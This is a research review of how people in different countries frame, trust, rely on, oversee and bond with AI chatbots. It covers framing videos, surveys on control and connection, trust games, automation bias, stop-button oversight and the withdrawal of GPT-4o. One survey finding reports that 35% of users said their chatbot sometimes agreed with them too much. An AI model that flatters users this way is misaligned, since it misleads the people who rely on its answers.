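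The tool and machine videos did not change beliefs about the models' minds, perhaps because most Americans already saw the models roughly that way. But people who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). This is evidence against the idea that presenting an AI as a companion makes people trust its answers. People may think an AI presented this way has more of a mind without thinking it is more accurate.

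A short description changed what people expected, so the third link holds in this experiment. To test the fourth, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants in August 2025 and asked them eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. One was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with a written response from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

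People relied on Theta far too heavily, agreeing with it on about 80% of the questions it got wrong. The video made almost no difference to overall agreement, which was 76.6% after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% with no video. Contradictions made people more cautious. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% when Theta was consistent to 62% when it was not. The drop was largest among those who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

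That last result is the best evidence here that a description can affect how guarded people are, but it is limited. Half of the contradictory responses were correct, so people who rejected more of them were more alert but did not necessarily judge better. The tool video had no such effect, although a machine and a tool are both instruments. The machine video may have worked more by teaching viewers how the system produces text than by telling them what sort of thing it is.

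Finding no overall difference in agreement rules out only a large effect. Suppose the companion video shifts expectations by *d* = 0.4 and expectations correlate with reliance at 0.3, as in the invented example at the start. The expected gap in reliance is then 0.12, and researchers would need more than 1,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. Chen and colleagues had about 150 per group. A lifetime of stories and habits could also have a stronger effect than a five-minute video.

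On the other hand, participants answered soon after watching the video, when its influence should have been strongest, and some of that influence faded with use. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated the models' thinking abilities before working with Theta gave them 5.83, and those who did so afterwards gave them 5.41. The tool group showed a similar drop. If this also happens outside the laboratory, using a product may weaken the influence of what people have heard about it.

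### Descriptions and behaviour in more than one country

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 76 Americans and 73 Indians for *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. Each participant wrote two short pieces, such as one about a favourite food or one asking a boss for two weeks' leave, while OpenAI's GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", such as the importance it gave to family, religion and politics. The researchers had obtained these by asking the model questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. They measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI's suggestions.

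Three groups saw the chart in different ways, and on average they relied on the AI 20.1% less than a group that did not see it. Only one of the three differed significantly on its own. People in that group saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values, and they took 24% of their text from the AI, against 36% for those who saw no chart. Gao and colleagues had expected the chart to work best when it showed the AI's values beside the participant's, but it did not. The significance test appears to count each person's two pieces as separate observations, which overstates the certainty if people who rely on the AI in one piece tend to do so in the other.

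Reliance fell in both countries, as the figures for that group show.

| Share of text from the AI | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No chart | 51% | 22% |
| Chart shown before any questions | 36% | 11% |

Indian participants cut their reliance by 15 percentage points (a 30% drop) and Americans by 11 points (a 48% drop). Each group had only about 20 people from each country, too few to show that either nationality responded more strongly. The difference in reliance between the countries (*d* = 0.84 across all groups) was about twice the effect of the chart (*d* = 0.40). That difference may not come from how Indians and Americans see AI, since some Indian participants may have welcomed more help with writing in English.

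The chart did not present the AI as a tool or a companion, and the researchers measured how much people wrote themselves, not whether they caught errors. Writing more in one's own words does guard against another danger, everyone's writing sounding the same. Gao and colleagues speculate that the comparison of values failed because it made the AI seem more like a person, and therefore more trustworthy. They cite Chen and colleagues among the evidence that a companion framing increases reliance, but Chen and colleagues found no such increase.

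In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) changed a chatbot's behaviour instead of its description, as did a ten-country experiment on humanlike design. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most, the chatbot behaved like a companion in one of 13 ways, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions of its own or calling the user "my darling". In others, it behaved neutrally, dismissed the user's feelings or pointed out that it was an AI. The researchers showed these conversations to 628 Americans, and then to 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, without telling them that a model had written both sides.

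In the four-country study, raters liked the companion-like chatbots slightly less than the neutral ones, found them slightly less humanlike and trusted them slightly less. The differences were only 0.03 to 0.06 of a scale point, detectable because the study had more than 35,000 sets of ratings. Claiming a relationship with the user lowered every rating. The study detected no difference between countries in how people reacted to companion-like behaviour, although Indians and Nigerians trusted the chatbots more to begin with.

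The study included no East Asian country, so this might not hold in Japan, where Castelo and Sarvary found people more comfortable with a robot that could understand and express emotions. Raters also read other people's conversations, and someone who dislikes seeing a chatbot call a stranger "darling" may enjoy being called that by their own. Validation appeared in 57% of the conversations in which the researchers had not asked for it, so many of the chatbots meant for comparison were somewhat companionable too.

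None of these experiments randomly gave people in different cultures a description of AI as a tool or a companion and then recorded how they guarded against errors or dependence. Chen and colleagues used these descriptions, but only with Americans. Gao and colleagues compared two countries, but used a chart of values instead. None of the researchers asked whom people blamed when the AI was wrong. An experiment that varied both the description and the culture would have to be large. Suppose that a companion description changes how much people check the AI's answers by *d* = 0.2 in one country and not at all in another. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 800 people for each description in each country, or more than 3,000 in all.

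### How much Americans differ among themselves

Outside experiments, people supply their own descriptions of AI. Cheng and colleagues asked Americans in a survey to complete the phrase "AI is like" and sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors. Some of these metaphors follow, with the change in each between May 2023 and August 2024.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
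| Tool | 10% | no clear change |
| Brain | 10% | no clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | fell |
| Assistant | 8% | rose |
| Robot | 8% | rose |
| Computer | 7% | fell |
| Teacher | 3% | rose |
| Friend | 2% | rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | no clear change |

No single view dominates, and several do not fit the division between tool and companion. An assistant, for example, takes orders as a tool does, but is also a person. Respondents gave metaphors for how AI works. A question about the user's relationship with AI would probably have drawn fewer comparisons with machines.

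Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how humanlike each metaphor was, based on whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Metaphors also became warmer, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. Each month's answers came from a new sample of about 1,000 people, so the trend shows a change across the population, not in particular individuals. Like the rise in Americans' concern about AI, this change was too quick for tradition to explain. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely than other Americans to use humanlike metaphors.

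The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University in North Carolina asked more directly about relationships in a survey from May 2026. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had recently used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a broad category that included entertainment. Its report, *The Rise of AI Companions*, is separate from the 2025 study of chatbot users with the same title described earlier. Among 1,000 of these users, 31% considered AI a friend, 53% did not, and 15% said it was more complicated than that. If the sample is representative, about 8% of online adults had used AI in these ways and considered it a friend. Among people aged 30 to 49, 38% had used AI in these ways, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over.

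Some users' descriptions fit neither framing. One called AI "a tool and minor confidante". Another called it a friendly tool and described an honest relationship in which it points out the user's flaws, adding, "I correct it whenever it gives me a wrong response". A third said it was just a tool, though they could be friendly with it if they wanted, and wrote, "I always double-check what AI tells me". These comments show that a person can have a friendly relationship with an AI and still check its work, but not how common this is, because the users chose whether to comment.

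Of the 1,000, 46% said they trusted the information and advice they got from AI completely or a lot, and 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. One in five had used AI to judge whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent, a way of guarding against dependence that itself relies on AI.

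## Control over AI and fair play towards it, 2024 to 2025

The framing experiments changed what people heard about an AI, but not the assumptions they already had. According to a theory from cultural psychology, those assumptions come from a general idea of how a person relates to the world, which people apply to AI as well.

In the *independent* model of the self, a person is separate from other people and the environment, acts on their own goals and feelings, and changes their surroundings to suit them. In the *interdependent* model, a person is connected to other people and the environment, and adjusts to what these require. Earlier research found that the independent model was more typical of European Americans and the interdependent model of Chinese people, while African Americans drew on both.

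Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to AI in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They reasoned that people with an independent model will want AI to stay under human control and in the background, as in "ambient intelligence", a vision of homes whose devices quietly respond to their owners' needs. People with an interdependent model expect the environment to act on them, so an AI that takes the initiative or has feelings should seem less alarming, and they may want a bond with it. These preferences don't require a belief that machines have souls, and Ge and colleagues point out that people may treat an AI as active and alive without likening it to a human.

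The two sets of wishes resemble the views of AI as a tool and as a companion. But control and connection are separate wishes in the theory, so the same person can have both.

### A survey about ideal AI

Ge and colleagues first ran a pilot study to check whether the three groups differed as the theory assumes. They showed 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people seven pictures of a person and their environment, with arrows of different sizes between them. Participants chose the picture closest to their ideal, from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The gap between European Americans and Chinese participants is roughly *d* = 0.6, and the two American groups did not differ significantly.

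The main study included 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people who passed attention checks. Each participant read about one of six imaginary future AI systems, chosen at random, which managed a home, looked after people's well-being, improved teamwork, helped people learn, protected wildlife or detected errors on an assembly line. They then rated how important it was for people to control what this AI does, and how important it was for people to feel connected with it, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important").

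They also made nine choices between two descriptions of an ideal AI, such as one with little autonomy and one with autonomy. In each pair, one AI had more of what Ge and colleagues call *capacities to influence*, qualities that let it act on people and not merely serve them. The table gives the two average ratings, then the share of each group that chose the more influential AI.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
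|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| AI interacts on terms made by AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |
| Average of all nine choices | 24% | 36% | 68% |

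The gap between European Americans and Chinese participants was 0.49 points on control and 1.20 on connection. Dividing these gaps by the standard deviation across all participants (0.94 and 1.21) gives *d* of about 0.5 and 1.0. The two groups' answers therefore overlapped by about 80% on control and 62% on connection.

The Chinese participants also cared about control, since their average rating of 3.72 is well above the middle of the scale. They rated control and connection about equally, while European Americans rated control much higher than connection. The groups differed mainly in whether they also wanted connection.

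Answering styles are unlikely to explain these differences. A habit of giving high ratings would have raised the Chinese scores on both questions, but their scores on control were lower. A habit of avoiding extremes could shrink the gap on connection but could not put the two groups on opposite sides of the midpoint, and the nine choices had no midpoint to pick.

### How far the survey supports the theory

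African Americans resembled European Americans on control but fell between European Americans and Chinese participants on connection and on the nine choices. The comparison is useful because both American groups live under the same national laws and can buy the same products, so national differences between China and the United States cannot explain why the two groups differ. Income, age or experience with AI might, but Ge and colleagues found that the difference remained after they controlled for these.

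The Chinese participants were also nearly nine years younger on average than the European Americans and more often men (70% against 46%), and they placed themselves higher on their country's income ladder. Controlling for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI barely changed the gaps, which became 0.44 on control and 1.25 on connection. Even with these controls, the few online volunteers were not a representative sample. The researchers recruited the Chinese participants through a survey platform in Beijing, and about a third failed the attention checks, compared with a tenth of the European Americans. Including those who failed did not change the results.

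The survey is weaker evidence that the model of the self is the cause. Ge and colleagues measured people's ideal relationship with the environment only in the pilot study, so in the main study they could not check whether people with a more interdependent ideal wanted more connection with AI, or whether this explained the gap between the groups. They found that the ratings of control and connection statistically accounted for part of the difference in the nine choices, a little under half by their figures. But those ratings are also preferences about AI, so the result doesn't show where any of these preferences come from.

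Control and connection were each measured with a single question, so there were no other answers to offset a misunderstanding. A "sense of connection" with an AI could mean affection or just a feeling that it understands the task, and it is hard to know what people meant by it when they were thinking of an assembly line. Only about 20 people in each group read about any one system, and the researchers pooled the results for all six. The nine choices are more consistent with one another, but some can be read in more than one way. An AI that "behaves differently across situations" could be adaptable or unreliable, and someone who chose it probably meant adaptable.

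The participants were also describing an ideal AI, which presumably makes few mistakes. A person can want such an AI to have autonomy and still insist on checking the AI they use now. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the stated preferences predict how people interact with AI.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey directly. The closest later test is the ten-country experiment in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). Its results partly agree with the survey's, because people in countries more culturally distant from the United States wanted humanlike AI more. But Japanese participants who used a more humanlike chatbot trusted it less and were less inclined to use it again, a reaction that a survey about ideal AI would not have measured.

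Japan also poses a different problem for the theory. Psychologists usually group it with China as interdependent, as *Examining the association between cultural self-construal and dream structures* does. But in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Japan scores higher on individualism (4.07) than Germany (3.38), India (2.08) or Nigeria (1.94), on a measure based on the World Values Survey. This measure reflects views on matters such as divorce, religion and authority, which is not the same as having an independent self, but the result is a reason not to apply Ge and colleagues' Chinese findings to East Asia as a whole. AI models may make the same generalisation. In the 2026 study, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treated Japan as more collectivist than its people's answers suggest.

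### Playing games with an AI

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used two games from economics to test how people treat an AI when their own money is at stake, which a survey of wishes cannot show. They recruited 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 people in the United States from one of their earlier studies. Each person played one game once, with either another participant or an AI, for points that converted into small sums of money.

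In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide the outcome. The second player can then share, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 points and leave the first player with nothing. The first player should cooperate only if they expect the second to share. The second player already knows the first has taken the risk, so choosing the 100 points is plain exploitation.

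In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player may defect out of greed or out of fear that the other will defect.

The AI cooperated as often as human players in the same position had. The researchers told participants that it was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions in a similar way to humans. The table shows how often people cooperated.

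| Game and role | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Americans were less than half as likely to share with an AI that had trusted them as with a person who had. The drop was much smaller in Japan. The 22-point gap between the two countries in sharing with the AI is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

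Different expectations of the AI do not explain the gap. Across both games, 57% of the Japanese and 63% of the Americans expected the AI to cooperate, a difference that could be due to chance. Americans took advantage of the AI even though most expected it to cooperate. This casts some doubt on any account in which culture affects behaviour only by changing what people expect an AI to do.

Karpus and colleagues write in their summary that the exploitation of cooperative AI is "absent in Japan", but their data support a more modest claim. Among Japanese participants whose co-player had cooperated in the Trust game, or who expected it to in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 61% cooperated with the AI and 69% with a human. That difference was not significant, but the researchers calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

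There is stronger evidence that the Japanese exploit AI *less* than Americans do. Among second players in the Trust game, the odds of sharing with an AI were 0.17 times the odds of sharing with a human in the United States, and 0.65 times in Japan. The second ratio is about four times the first, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 10.6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

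After the game, the researchers asked people how they felt about the result, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). Japanese participants who had exploited the AI reported guilt of 2.5 on average, against 0.7 for Americans, who felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5). The Japanese felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited a human or an AI, though those who exploited the AI also rated their happiness at 5.1. A reluctance to give extreme answers does not explain the pattern, because Japanese participants gave them as readily as Americans did when both players had cooperated. Guilt may have kept other Japanese players from exploiting the AI, but the study cannot show this because people reported their guilt only after choosing.

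Karpus and colleagues suggest that the Japanese might feel this way because they are more ready to believe that machines have feelings, care more about reputation, or tend to imagine the person behind the AI. They tested none of these explanations. The difference between the countries remained after they controlled for age, gender, knowledge of economics and how religious participants said they were. They use "culture" to mean only the country where a person lives, and say that language and economic or political circumstances could also have caused the difference. They also cite research in which Chinese people found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers. If an interdependent self made people treat machines fairly, the Chinese should have behaved more like the Japanese.

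The Japanese experiment took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the American data are even older. Cheng and colleagues found that Americans have since come to describe AI in more humanlike terms, so they may now treat it differently.

### Fairness towards an AI is not oversight

Karpus and colleagues were interested in encounters with machines that work for someone else, such as a cyclist meeting another person's driverless car. In these games, however, the AI's points went to nobody, and the researchers did not suggest otherwise. Americans who kept the 100 points may have reasoned that no one would lose anything. Other research suggests that people share more with a computer when they know that its winnings go to a person.

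Neither study measures oversight, because the players could cheat the AI but could not inspect its reasoning, correct it or switch it off. Whether people cheat an AI may not show how carefully they check its work or advice. People who feel guilty about exploiting an AI might also hesitate to shut one down, but neither study tested this.

Ge and colleagues' question about control is closer to the subject, but it measures how important respondents think it is for people to have control over AI, not what they would do themselves. Someone could think control is very important and still leave it to engineers or regulators. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025). They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed on 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness and transparency.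 The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference except for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group disengaged and describe it as leaving matters to regulators. Human control was not one of the 11 principles, so the results cannot be used to rank the four countries on it.

### Who should have the last word

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries between February and November 2023 for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. They asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were equally accurate. They also asked patients to choose between an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow and a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. The table combines some of the answers to the first question.

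| Region | Doctor decides, alone or after using AI | Doctor and AI have equal authority | AI decides, alone or with a doctor | Prefer the AI they can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 84% | 11% | 5% | 68% |
| South America | 81% | 12% | 7% | 81% |
| North America | 79% | 14% | 7% | 80% |
| Africa | 76% | 16% | 8% | 72% |
| Asia | 73% | 17% | 10% | 63% |

Patients in Asia were the least likely to want a doctor to have the final say, which fits the direction of Ge and colleagues' result. But the gap with Europe was 11 points, and nearly three-quarters of Asian patients still wanted the doctor to decide. The second item matters for oversight because people cannot easily check reasoning they cannot follow. On that item, European patients answered more like Asian patients than like North American ones.

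These averages combine varied countries, since "Asia" covers hospitals from Turkey to Japan and "North America" includes Mexico. The researchers surveyed willing patients in participating departments and found substantial differences between hospitals. The item also concerns a doctor's authority, so the answers may reflect how much patients trust their doctors as well as what they think of AI. Wanting a doctor to decide is different from wanting to check the AI oneself.

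### Whether people use the control they have

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest cross-national experiment on whether people keep or give up their own judgement. The study recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, randomly correct or incorrect, and could keep or change their answer.

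People changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, how often they did so depended on their familiarity with AI. The predicted rate was 19% for the least familiar, 29% for the moderately familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI are overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they gain more. If so, countries could differ in how they use AI advice simply because the technology reached them at different times. But Horowitz and Kahn used country only as a statistical control and did not report results for each one, so their experiment does not show whether the Japanese override an AI less often than Americans do.

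Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that a later study of military cadets suggested training could also reduce the risk of people relying too much on AI, though he cautioned that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces.

Editing a draft is a more everyday way of reviewing AI output. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) measured how much of the text Japanese and American participants kept when given AI drafts of work emails. The researchers expected direct drafts to suit the Americans and indirect drafts, which left more unsaid, to suit the Japanese. The Japanese kept 90% of the indirect drafts and 87% of the direct ones, while the Americans kept 95% of the direct drafts and 94% of the indirect ones.

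The Americans changed less of the AI's text than the Japanese did, although Ge and colleagues' American participants rated control over AI highly. The two studies involved different people and tasks, and the researchers tested the effect of the draft's style within each country, not the difference between countries. People may also edit an email to sound more like themselves, without looking for mistakes. Still, the result does not support the idea that Americans' stated wish for control makes them read AI's writing more closely.

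Even people whose job is to oversee AI may not correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a biased AI or a fairer one. Both groups followed the advice in about 55% of cases. They rejected many recommendations, but rejected discriminatory ones no more often than others. The Commission's own account of the experiment (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The study covered only two countries, both in the European Union, so it provides little evidence about East and West. But it shows why counting how often people override an AI is a poor measure of oversight, since an overseer who rejects advice at random would score as well as one who catches the errors.

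Comparisons between countries have largely overlooked the act of stopping a system, which differs from reviewing its advice. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the European Union requires a stop button but does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. It calls the human at the stop point "a fragile instrument" and cites Green's study of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that the policies rely on checks people cannot perform. It also warns that frontline staff are blamed for systems they do not control. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection publication, similarly questions whether operators have the authority to decide and a working means of overriding the system.

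These conditions make it hard to compare countries. Nurses in one country may stop a faulty system less often than nurses in another because they see it as a colleague, or because they need a supervisor's permission to turn it off. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give people in both countries the same system, the same fault, and the same authority to stop it.

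## Attachment to chatbots across countries, 2025 to 2026

Chinese participants in Ge and colleagues' survey cared much more than European Americans about feeling connected with an ideal AI, but wanting a bond with an imaginary system is not the same as becoming attached to a real one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied attachment more directly. They asked people how they would feel about a warm conversation with a chatbot, had thousands of people chat with one, and read what users posted when a model they were fond of disappeared. Some of this work is also relevant to whether people who are open to a bond with a chatbot notice when they start to depend on it.

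### Imagined conversations

*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports two studies of 1,659 people in all. The first involved 419 students of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent at a Canadian university. The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot, then read a short text exchange. The researchers told some students that one party was a chatbot and others that both were human, though the words were the same. Everyone also read that the person in the exchange had felt very emotionally connected and could imagine a lasting friendship. The students rated how much they approved of this and how unnerved they felt.

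The effect sizes in the table measure how much students within each group favoured the human over the chatbot, so a higher number means more reserve about chatbots.

| Comparison | East Asian descent | European descent |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy a friend more than a chatbot | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Would enjoy a stranger more than a chatbot | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Approved more of bonding with a human | 0.88 | 1.26 |
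| Felt more unnerved by bonding with a chatbot | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Students of both backgrounds favoured humans every time, but those of East Asian descent did so less strongly. The difference between backgrounds is modest, a little under 0.4 in the last two rows. Folk and colleagues excluded the many students who failed a simple question about whether the exchange had involved a chatbot. When they put those students back in, the difference in approval shrank and was no longer significant.

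The students attended one university and took the survey in one language, so national laws, prices and translation cannot explain the gap. Upbringing might explain it. Students of East Asian descent born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those born there (*d* = 0.25), which fits the idea that growing up in Canada makes people less keen on chatbots. The comparison was exploratory, though, and students born abroad may differ in other ways. For example, some may find it less daunting to speak a second language with a chatbot than with a stranger.

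The preregistered second study compared 360 adults in the United States with 314 in China and 310 in Japan. Chinese participants differed most from Americans. They expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, whereas Americans ranked the chatbot last. They also approved of someone bonding with a chatbot nearly as much as with a human (*d* = 0.18, a difference that could be due to chance), while Americans clearly approved more of the human bond (*d* = 0.60).

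The Japanese results were weaker. Japanese participants expected to enjoy talking with a chatbot, relative to talking with a person, more than Americans did. But they judged other people's bonds with chatbots about as negatively as Americans did. They also felt more unnerved than Americans by the conversation, whether it was with a chatbot or a person. Folk and colleagues suggest that China stands out because social chatbots are more common there. Xiaoice, for example, has had more than 600 million registered users since 2014.

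A tendency to avoid extreme answers could explain part of this, especially in Japan, because it lowers ratings of friends and raises ratings of chatbots. It cannot explain Chinese respondents' preference for a chatbot over a stranger.

### Whether anthropomorphism explains the gap

Folk and colleagues also measured a possible cause of the differences between countries in each individual, which most of the early robot comparisons had not done. They asked the adults in the second study how much they attributed human qualities to technology. The Chinese scored highest, then the Japanese, then the Americans. Accounting for these scores narrowed the gap in expected enjoyment between Americans and each of the other two groups, even when the researchers added animism, general anthropomorphism and exposure to advanced technology as rival explanations.

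The researchers conclude that cultural differences in both studies stem primarily from anthropomorphism, but the Canadian figures are too weak to support this. The general measure of anthropomorphism did not explain the difference in the Canadian data. A question about how far the average robot has consciousness explained some of it, by their figures 0.06 of a total gap of 0.55, or about a ninth, but the researchers picked that question out after seeing the data. The two groups of students did not differ in animism.

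Even the stronger result from the second study doesn't settle the direction of cause, since people who enjoy talking to chatbots may come to see them as more human. Folk and colleagues think each may increase the other. Seeing human qualities in technology is also close to seeing it as a companion. The finding that Chinese people expect to enjoy chatbots partly because they see them as more humanlike is useful, but it doesn't explain why they see them that way. The Japanese scores complicate the explanation further, because Ikari and colleagues, using a different questionnaire, had found no average difference in anthropomorphism between Japan and the United States.

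### Four minutes with GPT-4o in ten countries

Folk and colleagues point out that East Asian participants might look forward to using a chatbot more than Americans do but enjoy it no more when they use it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports two experiments in which 3,500 people across ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The experiments did not include China because the researchers could not get access to the model there.

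In the first experiment, 1,100 people talked to the chatbot for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They then rated it from 1 ("completely machine-like") to 5 ("completely humanlike"). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The difference was about 0.57 standard deviations (*d*), and the two groups' answers overlapped by about 78%. The researchers divided the countries into these groups after seeing the results, which tends to make the gap look larger.

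Ratings were lower in Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany than in the other six countries. Those four are all high-income and the other six are all middle-income, so the ratings divide by income rather than between East and West. It is unclear why income would matter. Richer people may have had more practice with chatbots, but people who had used AI a lot rated this chatbot no differently from people who had used it little.

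Japanese participants in Folk's study attributed more human qualities to technology than Americans did, but Japanese people who had just talked to a chatbot rated it about as humanlike as Americans or Germans rated theirs. The two questions may measure different things, since a person could believe that machines have minds and still find this chatbot's replies too quick or too stiff to seem human. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly.

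### Making the chatbot more human

The second experiment tested the effects of making a chatbot more humanlike. It involved 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil.

- *Design characteristics* covered appearance and delivery. In the humanlike version the chatbot had a human emoji and a local first name, wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the length and speed of its replies. In the other it had a robot emoji and replied in a fast, steady, neutral way.
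- *Conversational sociability* covered how it treated the user. In the humanlike version it was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In the other it kept to facts and the task.

Combining the two gave four chatbots, and about 600 people used each. People rated the most humanlike one 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale than the least humanlike one. That is more than half the gap between the two groups of countries in the first experiment, so a chatbot's design can have much of the effect that nationality does. The paper's summary describes the increase as reliable across all the countries. But when each country was analyzed separately, the most humanlike version produced a clear increase only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in India, Egypt or Japan.

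To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth real money, and asked how many they wanted to send to the chatbot. The points sent were tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People knew the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so sending many meant trusting it to return a fair share anyway. They sent almost the same amount to the most and the least humanlike chatbots (*d* = 0.002). This is a more informative null result than Chen and colleagues' experiment with videos could give, because the groups were large enough to rule out an effect as small as *d* = 0.20. People also did not see the humanlike chatbot as more competent or intelligent, which may be why they did not see it as more trustworthy.

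People sent the most humanlike chatbot more messages (*d* = 0.25, an overlap of about 90%). That chatbot also wrote more without being instructed to, so it and the users may have prompted each other to write more. Every chat ended after four or five minutes, so the count measures how actively people chatted, but not whether they would come back every night. A bet of 100 points is also weak evidence about the trust of someone who tells a chatbot about a failing marriage. The researchers deliberately kept the conversations to harmless subjects and warn that the results may not apply to people in distress.

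### Brazil and Japan

The country results are the most quoted part of the study, and the least certain. Brazilians who used a more humanlike chatbot wrote more, trusted it more, and were more likely to want to use it again and see it as a friend. In Japan, people who used a chatbot with a human name, emojis and irregular timing but no warmth trusted it less than those who used the plainest version, and were less willing to use it again or see it as a friend. A speculative explanation in the study is that Japanese people are familiar with humanlike machines, so they have higher standards and notice when human touches are fake. Users may also have simply found the mix of friendly features and an impersonal manner odd.

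Each version had about 100 users per country. With groups that small, a study has a good chance of detecting only effects of about *d* = 0.40 or larger, well above the 0.25 found for messages across all six countries. The researchers also examined six outcomes for three versions in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. Three related answers from the same 100 Japanese people are not independent evidence of an effect.

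Finding an effect in Brazil and none in Egypt also does not establish that the two countries differ. With 100 people per version, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between two countries' effects only if that difference was at least about *d* = 0.56. The researchers call these results exploratory and say they do not support firm conclusions about any country, but they also write that the findings show that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture. They wrote their plan in advance but did not formally register it because of an upload problem. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots.

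The experiments are evidence against the fear that a more humanlike chatbot makes people everywhere trust it more, at least in a short and harmless chat. They also give a reason to doubt that people in Japan welcome humanlike chatbots more than others do. They did not include China, the most favourable country in Folk's study.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and, without warning, removed GPT-4o, the model used in those experiments, for most users in many countries at once. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. The reactions showed what GPT-4o had meant to users. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

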